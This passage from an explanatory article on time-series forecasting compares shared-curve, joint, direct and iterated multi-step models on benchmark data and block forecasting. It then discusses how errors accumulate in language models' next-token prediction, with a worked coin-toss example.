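The gains from sharing did not always follow the order that the theory predicts. In another experiment, with five kinds of Gaussian process, the shared-curve model had the lowest error for all five, but the joint model was no better than the direct model for any of them.

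Wolff and colleagues then compared the methods on 16 collections of real series from forecasting competitions, using four types of network to process the history and giving each method the same number of parameters. The shared-curve model beat the joint model in 40 of 64 comparisons, with an average improvement of 2.6% across all 64. The difference exceeded two standard errors in 20 comparisons, of which 12 favoured the shared-curve model and 8 favoured the joint model. The shared-curve model beat iteration in 58 comparisons, with an average improvement of 19%.

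The largest gains came with hourly data, where the forecasts covered 48 steps. The table gives the root mean squared error as a share of that of a naive forecast:

| Network | Shared curves | Joint | Direct | Iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Convolutional | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| S4 (state-space) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

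The shared-curve and joint models performed about equally on yearly data with six steps or fewer. This fits the theory, since more horizons provide more effective information. But the best possible forecast of a real series is unknown, so these comparisons cannot separate approximation error from estimation error.

### Blocks of forecasts in pretrained models

According to Wolff and colleagues, current pretrained forecasters either produce a fixed set of horizons at once or iterate. A model can also combine the two by forecasting a block of values, adding the block to its input and forecasting the next block. Ben Taieb and Atiya describe an earlier version, which fits direct models for the first few horizons and then reuses them.

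Longer blocks reduce the approximation error from iterating but increase estimation error. Two earlier examples illustrate this at a horizon of 20 steps. The estimation errors are for a correct first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, and the approximation errors are for a one-lag model of the signal observed with measurement error. In both, the forecaster iterates a direct forecast whose horizon is the length of the block:

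| Block length | Passes | Estimation error, times $n/\sigma^2$ | Extra approximation error from iterating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7.3 | 0.0037 |
| 5 | 4 | 9.7 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 2 | 15.2 | 0.0009 |
| 20 | 1 | 46.3 | 0 |

Forecasting 20 steps in two blocks of ten removes three-quarters of the extra approximation error, with a third of the estimation error of a single 20-step forecast. A pretrained model learns from many series, so long blocks should add less estimation error and be more attractive.

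A model that forecasts in blocks still has the curvature error if it feeds its average forecast back into the input. Sampling whole paths removes this error, but only if the model draws the values within a block jointly. If it draws each value separately from its own distribution, it loses the correlation between neighbouring values, and the next pass starts from an unrealistically jagged path.

### Misspecification in next-token prediction

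Language models also work by iteration. They assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), draw one, and add it to the input. Because they feed back a drawn token rather than an average, they avoid the curvature error, but small errors in the probabilities still accumulate over a long text.

Let $p$ be the true distribution of texts and $q$ the distribution that the model would learn from unlimited data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them for a text of $h$ tokens is a sum over positions:

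$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{1:h}\,\|\,q_{1:h})=\sum_{s=1}^{h}E_p\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid\text{past}_s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid\text{past}_s)\big)\Big].$$

If each position contributes the same amount $\delta$, the total is $h\delta$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any event then differ by at most $\sqrt{h\delta/2}$. With $\delta=0.0002$, the limit is 1 percentage point for one token and 10 percentage points for 100 tokens.

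Next-token training minimises the average log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. With unlimited data, this also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution over whole texts to the model's, whereas one-step least squares need not minimise the multi-step error. But the model with the smallest divergence can be poor by other measures.

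For example, suppose that texts are sequences of fair coin tosses, except that 1% of them also contain a special symbol. The forecaster must choose between two misspecified models. The first produces fair tosses but never the symbol, so its probability for any event is wrong by at most about 1 percentage point, whatever the text length. The second allows the symbol but gives heads 60% of the time. The second model has lower log loss, because the first gives zero probability to texts that occur. Yet over 100 tosses, the second model's probability for some events, such as more than 55 heads, is wrong by nearly 70 percentage points, and the error approaches 100 points as the texts get longer.
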